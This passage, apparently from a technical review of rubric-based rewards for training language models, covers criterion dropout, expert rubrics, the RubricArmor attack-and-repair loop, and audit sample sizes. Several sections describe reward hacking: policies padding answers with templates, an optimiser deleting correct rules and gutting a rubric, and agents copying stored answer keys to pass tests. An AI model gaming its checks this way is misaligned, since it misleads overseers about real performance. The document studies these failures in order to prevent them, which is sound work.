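All the rollouts for a prompt must have the same criteria dropped, or GRPO would be comparing scores based on different criteria. The program selects the criteria to drop again at the next step and uses the full rubric for evaluation. The method requires no extra grader calls and has only one setting, the fraction of criteria to drop.

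Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If dropout removes each criterion independently with 50% probability, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16. Dropout should therefore slow learning that depends on one criterion more than it slows general improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

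Dropout can also remove the most important criterion. If it dropped the bicarbonate rubric's criteria for the recommended dose, the calculation steps and the interpretation of the blood values, the answer recommending all 780 mEq would earn 1.7 / 3.3 = 0.52. The two cautious answers would earn 1.6 / 3.3 = 0.48, so that training step would push the policy toward the dangerous dose. Over many training steps, the policy should still move toward the answers that the full rubric ranks higher, but a developer might want to keep essential criteria in every step. Yang and colleagues mention this option without testing it.

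One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, scored the policy's answers to a different set of prompts with different rubrics. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, every science answer hit the length limit, and many were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

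The table shows the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

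At least one dropout rate helped in every row, and scores on the training prompts hardly changed. In science, the largest model gained most on criteria that require comparisons or limitations, which a template can't easily satisfy. For each subject, the team also extended two of the 8-billion-parameter runs, one without dropout and one with 50% dropout, to two full passes through the data, and the model trained with dropout stayed ahead.

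Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, dropping 60% gave 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. A method that instead gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the rollouts did worse still (27.0%).

The gains in medicine are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. When the team repeated one set-up, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, which is no better than the run without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model in science are harder to attribute to chance.

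Some rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words. If two criteria are near copies, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria in advance and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the published comparison, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of size and subject. But the 2.8-point lead came from the one set-up that was run twice, and it shrinks to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are counted.

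Dropout delays the decline more than it raises the peak score. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped, but both policies then lost more than 16 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than the dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is most useful alongside early stopping, because with it a policy that is stopped too late loses fewer points.

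Dropout also leaves many grading errors in place. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini still credited the largest model with 38% of medical criteria and 35% of science criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected, down from 42% and 43% without dropout. Hiding criteria also can't add a missing one. If no criterion penalises a false claim about a second drug, no dropout rate will make the policy avoid it. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that remedies that act during training don't fix defects in the rubric.

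## What people still have to specify

An LLM grader scores individual outputs, while people spend their time on the objective, the criteria, the reference answers, the rules and the checks. For the bicarbonate question, GPT-4o wrote the seven criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues chose the data and its reference answers, decided how much each label was worth and picked HealthBench as the final test. When a rubric lacks a criterion, a person or another model has to notice and add it. Somebody also has to write any special rule, such as one that always scores an overdose zero.

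### A hundred expert judgements as a reward

A grader can apply expert judgement to many more outputs than the experts rate themselves. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, trained a model to rewrite search queries. They first collected expert judgements on about 100 rewrites. For each one, the expert saw the question, the rewrite and the passages it retrieved, then rated from 0 to 2 how well those passages answered the question.

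The experts also explained their ratings, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria. A rewrite should keep the question's meaning (weight 0.35), keep important names and dates (0.25), add terms that narrow the search (0.25) and be a clean, single-line query (0.15). A grader scores the rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

Code computes the rest of the reward. It scores how highly the search ranks passages that contain the answer, then multiplies the result by two soft gates. One gate falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the rewrite loses words and names from the question, and the other falls towards 0.5 if the text is malformed. The two parts then combine:

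reward = a × retrieval score × gates + (1 − a) × rubric score

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and a rewrite retrieves the best possible passages but keeps only half the question's words and names. The first gate and the gated retrieval score are then both 0.775. If the grader gives full marks for meaning and form and half marks for the other two criteria, the rubric score is 0.75 and the reward is 0.77.

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 79,000 questions and tested it on 9,000 others.

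| Method | Answer in the top 3 passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by a prompted model | 67.9% |
| Training with a hit-or-miss reward | 68.0% |
| Training with the gated retrieval score | 71.9% |
| The same with 15% of the reward from the rubric | 74.0% |
| The same with 30% from the rubric | 73.6% |
| The same with 45% from the rubric | 73.9% |

Adding the rubric raised the result by about 2 points. The sampling error on each figure is about half a point, but each policy was trained only once. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over the hit-or-miss reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The reward was also not the only difference in that comparison, because the program resampled groups with identical scores in every run except the hit-or-miss one.

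Two graders not used in training also gave higher ratings to the answers that a fixed model wrote from the retrieved passages. The average rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small but consistent gain.

The experiment also shows why people have to state the objective exactly. When the reward counted the top ten passages instead of the top three, the policy trained without the rubric put an answer in the top three 69.0% of the time, less often than with no query rewriting. With the rubric, the same change lowered that rate by less than half a point. The rubric score is based on the query itself, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

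These results provide little evidence about specialist knowledge, because the questions came from Natural Questions, a public set of Google searches, and not from financial documents. Bansal and colleagues also drew the examples in the grader's prompt from the same 100 judgements they used to check the grader, and they give no figure for how often it agreed with the experts.

### Weights and missing criteria

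Tripling the rubric's share of the reward, from 15% to 45%, changed the Vanguard results by less than half a point. The weights within a rubric may not matter much either, since Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that set them without lowering the HealthBench score. The score fell from 37.2% to 34.9% when they kept only the essential criteria, but stayed at 37.2% when they removed the pitfall criteria. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

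Expert time is therefore probably better spent on finding missing criteria than on adjusting weights. The exception is an error that high scores on other criteria should not offset, which calls for a gate rather than a weight.

Even with reasonable weights, the total score can rise during training while the scores for some dimensions of the rubric fall, as Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. Their method compares rollouts with each other on each dimension separately, which made improvement more stable in chat, science and medicine. A simpler precaution is to plot every criterion's score during training. A person still has to decide whether a decline in one is acceptable.

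### Criteria from experts and from models

Models are good at listing what a prompt explicitly requests, but they often miss what it implies. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, should include rest breaks even if the prompt doesn't mention them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such omissions matter, using 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists.

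Graders that wrote their own rubrics picked the better response about 58% of the time. Accuracy was about 27 points higher with human-written rubrics. Extra computation at test time did little for the model-written rubrics, and the gap remained.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 40% of the selected pairs, which is worse than chance. But reinforcement learning can push a policy towards responses that look better than they are, so these difficult cases matter more in training than their frequency in ordinary text suggests.

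The difference between model-written and expert-written rubrics is smaller when experts rate the rubrics themselves. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks in which a model uses websites and other software. Model-written rubrics scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 on relevance, overlap and completeness, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-written ones. The model-written rubrics sometimes left out special cases, such as what to do when a website limits the number of requests. A policy can exploit such an omission even when the rubric looks nearly complete.

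In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-generated rubrics captured some of the general intent but not the detailed clinical criteria that people had written. The model's rubrics came closer to the human-written ones when it was shown examples that people had written for similar questions.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier HealthBench result, in which model-written rubrics trained a policy as well as physicians' rubrics did. The reference answers probably explain the difference. Without them, policies trained on rubrics from six models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model worked about as well as those from a model ten times its size. When o3-mini wrote rubrics with reference answers, the trained policy's score rose from 32.4% to 35.9%. An expert who has written a good answer may therefore have supplied much of what the rubric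 needs, and a model can fill in the rest.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A model can also find gaps by trying to cheat. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, built a system called RubricArmor that tests and repairs each rubric before training begins:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
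3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

Rubric revision stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric catches this error.

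On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better response a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, the result was 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieves much less. In one test, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

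The team then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' responses with those of a fixed model on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate for length, and Arena-Hard adjusts it for style, including length and formatting.

| Policy and adjustment | Untrained | Direct rubric | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
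| Qwen2.5-3B, length | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, length | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, style | 26.6% | 28.1% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, style | 53.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, style | 72.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 75.6% |

RubricArmor came first in every row, but its leads over the next-best method are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which implies a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points. The 8.7-point gain over the untrained 3-billion-parameter policy is much harder to attribute to chance.

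For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the adjustments also changed which method came first. Before adjustment, the *Chasing the Tail* method, which refines rubrics on excellent answers, led RubricArmor by 40.0% to 39.6% on AlpacaEval and by less than 0.1 points on Arena-Hard. After adjustment, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% on AlpacaEval and by 56.6% to 55.0% on Arena-Hard. Part of the *Chasing the Tail* method's success seems to have come from length and formatting.

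GPT-4.1-mini graded the training rollouts, and it may give high scores to the same kinds of responses as the final judge. HealthBench-Hard is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria. RubricArmor raised the three policies' average scores on this benchmark by 2.0, 3.3 and 2.7 points, even though the training prompts were general.

No person takes part in the attacks or repairs, but the system relies on its judge to identify serious flaws. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the repaired rubric. If the judge does not flag a long, reassuring medical answer that never recommends seeing a doctor, attacks that produce such answers will not count as successes, and the rubric will not be repaired to catch them.

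### Reference answers and rules written as code

Reference answers and code can also be wrong, and an optimiser will follow their errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of work with agents that review contracts and grade software. One model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt, and the system kept the versions that scored best. This changes prompts instead of parameters, but it similarly selects for whatever the grader scores highly.

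In one case, a faulty import step had labelled a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In another, the optimiser replaced a grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader stopped returning ratings, and the program filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Those 3s were closer to the human scores than the grader's real ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

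Some agents found stored answer keys among their files and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the keys. The copying was exposed by one badly written case, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, something no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

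His main recommendation is to let coded checks overrule the language model. Code can confirm that an output has the right format, that a rubric still contains its criteria and that a change hasn't lowered the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, such checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. A language model had already approved six of these, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

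Grading rules written as code also need testing. One rule compared an extract from a contract with a reference extract and required at least half of the words found in either to appear in both. It rejected correct extracts that had left out standard phrases. Someone has to read a few of the outputs each rule rejects and a few it accepts.

### Keeping up with a changing policy

An expert still has work to do after training starts, because the policy begins to produce outputs that the expert never saw. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert feedback a grader needs as this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. They used Claude Opus models as the expert so that they could afford to compare each method with training on expert scores alone.

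The policy trained on scores from a weaker grader until the expert's scores began to fall. The team then collected new expert feedback, updated the grader and continued. They measured success as the share of the possible gain that each method achieved:

share recovered = (final score − initial score) / (score from training on the expert − initial score)

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
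| Weak model with the expert's original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weak model with rubrics based on expert feedback | 35% | 35% |
| Weak model fine-tuned on a small set of expert feedback | 80% | 100% |

For stories, the rubrics required about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than training on the expert directly. Almost none of these were used to write the rubrics, since each rubric used feedback on only ten stories. Most were used to choose between rubrics and to check whether the policy had started to get worse. If each sample took a person ten minutes, the feedback for one rubric would take under two hours, and all 3,000 samples would take 500 hours.

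The first rubric revision produced most of the gain, and later revisions did not stop the expert's score from falling. For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, using up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training for stories and 10 times fewer for plans.

The expert's comments were more valuable than its scores. With a grader trained only on scores, performance declined within 200 steps of every update, while a grader trained with only the comments did as well as one that had both. Human experts could therefore explain what is wrong with an output without scoring it. But the expert here was Claude Opus, which is probably more consistent than a group of human experts would be, so people might need to give more feedback than it did.

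### How far automation can go

Automation has already removed much of the work. RLHF for language models usually requires tens of thousands of labels, whereas the Vanguard team used about 100 expert judgements. RubricArmor finds gaps without human help, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, so the criteria change at every step. Models are also likely to get better at inferring what a prompt implies, so the gap found by RubricBench in models available in early 2026 may narrow.

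People still supply the evidence that these methods work. The tests of RubricArmor rely on known preferences and physicians' criteria, and the HealthBench rubrics did best with reference answers. If a model wrote the rubric, applied it and judged the result, the developer could not tell improvement from a mistake common to all three steps.

Some choices also have no correct answer. A short medical answer may be easier for a worried patient to use, while a longer one may prevent a rare mistake. A model can describe this trade-off and predict what the developer would choose, but the developer can only confirm the prediction by making the choice. Models will therefore probably write most of the criteria, while people decide what the criteria should achieve.

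### How many outputs to audit

An audit compares the grader with a more trusted measure on a sample of outputs, which must not have been used to tune the grader. Wahi tuned a grader of software quality until it matched 80% of human ratings for 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 directories, the same grader matched 51.9%.

The drop may have causes other than overfitting. People rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the other 39. If the grader was tuned on the 15 that people rated, it matched 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). It may have overfit the small set, or the model's labels may have been less reliable than people's ratings. The 80% is also very uncertain, since 12 matches out of 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

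Rewriting the rubric did not help. The grader matched 25 of the 54 ratings at the start and between 23 and 25 over four revisions. Having it explain its reasoning before giving a score raised the number of matches from 23 to 28, though Wahi ran each version only once.

The right sample size depends on what the developer wants to find out. To estimate how often the grader is right, with 95% confidence:

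outputs needed = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

Here p is the expected rate of agreement. If the grader is right about 80% of the time, a margin of 10 points requires 62 outputs and a margin of 5 points requires 246.

Finding rare faults requires a different sample-size calculation. If a fault affects a share f of outputs, the chance that n random outputs all lack it is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/f.

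Detecting a fall in the average score between two checkpoints, with an 80% chance of success, requires about:

outputs per checkpoint = 16 × (standard deviation of scores / size of the fall)²

| Purpose of the audit | Sample |
|---|---|
| Estimate agreement of about 80% to within 10 points | 62 outputs |
| Estimate agreement of about 80% to within 5 points | 246 outputs |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a fault in 5% of outputs | 59 outputs |
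| Have a 95% chance of seeing a fault in 1% of outputs | 299 outputs |
| Detect a 4-point fall when scores have a standard deviation of 10 | About 100 per checkpoint |
| Detect that readers prefer the new version 60% of the time | About 200 comparisons |

Ye and Benton also used 100 expert samples for each check on the policy, but they needed about 1,000 to measure the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores. Very small samples are useful only for detecting severe failures. In most of Wahi's tests, the held-out set had four to eight cases, so one case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

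These figures assume independent outputs, so ten verdicts on one answer don't count as ten samples, and neither do ten answers to one prompt. Selecting outputs at random is usually best because it gives an unbiased estimate. Ye and Benton also tried selecting the outputs on which the grader was least certain or disagreed most with the expert, and the resulting graders were no better.

A developer who keeps using the same audit sample to choose between rubrics or checkpoints will gradually overfit to that sample. The final measurement therefore needs outputs that weren't used in any earlier decision.

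### Choosing a reward for four tasks

Before choosing a reward, the developer should write down what the trained model has to achieve and set aside a measure of it that training will never use. The choice then depends on the available checks:

- If code can check the result quickly and correctly, use that check as the reward.
- If a valid check exists but is too slow, train on a rubric and run the real check on a sample.
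- If only experts can judge the result, have them supply criteria or reference answers, and add gates for errors that nothing should offset.
- If people disagree about what is good, decide whose judgement counts and have those people compare outputs during training.

Arithmetic with known answers needs only an exact check, but people still have to decide whether forms such as 448/15625 and 0.028672 count as equal. The audit should focus on rejected answers, since all the errors found in the rule-based checker described earlier were correct answers it had rejected. Reading 59 rejected answers gives a 95% chance of seeing a given type of mistake if it accounts for at least 5% of rejections.

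The real test of training text, such as SEAL's self-edits, is to fine-tune a model on it. A rubric could reject inaccurate self-edits and score the rest by their number of distinct facts, with no extra credit for length. To audit the rubric, the developer takes new passages with five self-edits each and fine-tunes separate copies of the model on the grader's pick and a random pick. With five questions per passage, three seeds and answer accuracy near 40%, the difference between two equally good self-edits would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Averaging over 100 passages reduces this to 1.8 points, which is enough to detect a 5-point advantage about 80% of the time.

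That audit takes 600 fine-tuning runs, or about 5 hours on two H100s at SEAL's rate. SEAL's training took only 12 hours, so for a run that small the developer might as well use the real test as the reward. For a full pass through SQuAD, the audit would take about 0.2% as long as using the real test throughout. If the grader's picks are no better than random ones, the developer has lost 5 hours instead of a whole training run.

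Criteria for medical advice need to come from physicians, or from a model that works from physicians' answers. A gate should give no reward to an answer that makes a dangerous recommendation, such as the full 780 mEq of bicarbonate, or that contains a serious factual error anywhere. Factual errors need a gate because the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied rewarded completeness while factual correctness fell. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a less strict alternative for clinical notes. Its reward combines the share of a note's claims that the patient's conversation supports with the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes, so adding unsupported claims or omitting supported ones lowers the reward.

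For the audit, physicians should read a random sample of answers that passed the gate, without seeing the rubric. If they find no serious errors in 299 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passing answers contain one. At five minutes per answer, this takes about 25 hours. If they find even one serious error, the developer can't make this claim from that sample and should find out why the gate missed the error.

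For creative writing, a rubric can cover the requested subject, the length, the consistency of the plot and a few qualities the developer wants to encourage. The rubric will probably stop being useful early in training, as it did for the stories in Ye and Benton's experiments. Readers should therefore compare stories from the current policy with stories from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 comparisons, each with a different prompt, while detecting a 55% preference takes nearly 800. If readers no longer prefer the newer stories while the grader's scores keep rising, the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint and use the readers' comments to revise the rubric or fine-tune the grader. The readers should belong to the intended audience, since a magazine editor and a ten-year-old may prefer different stories.
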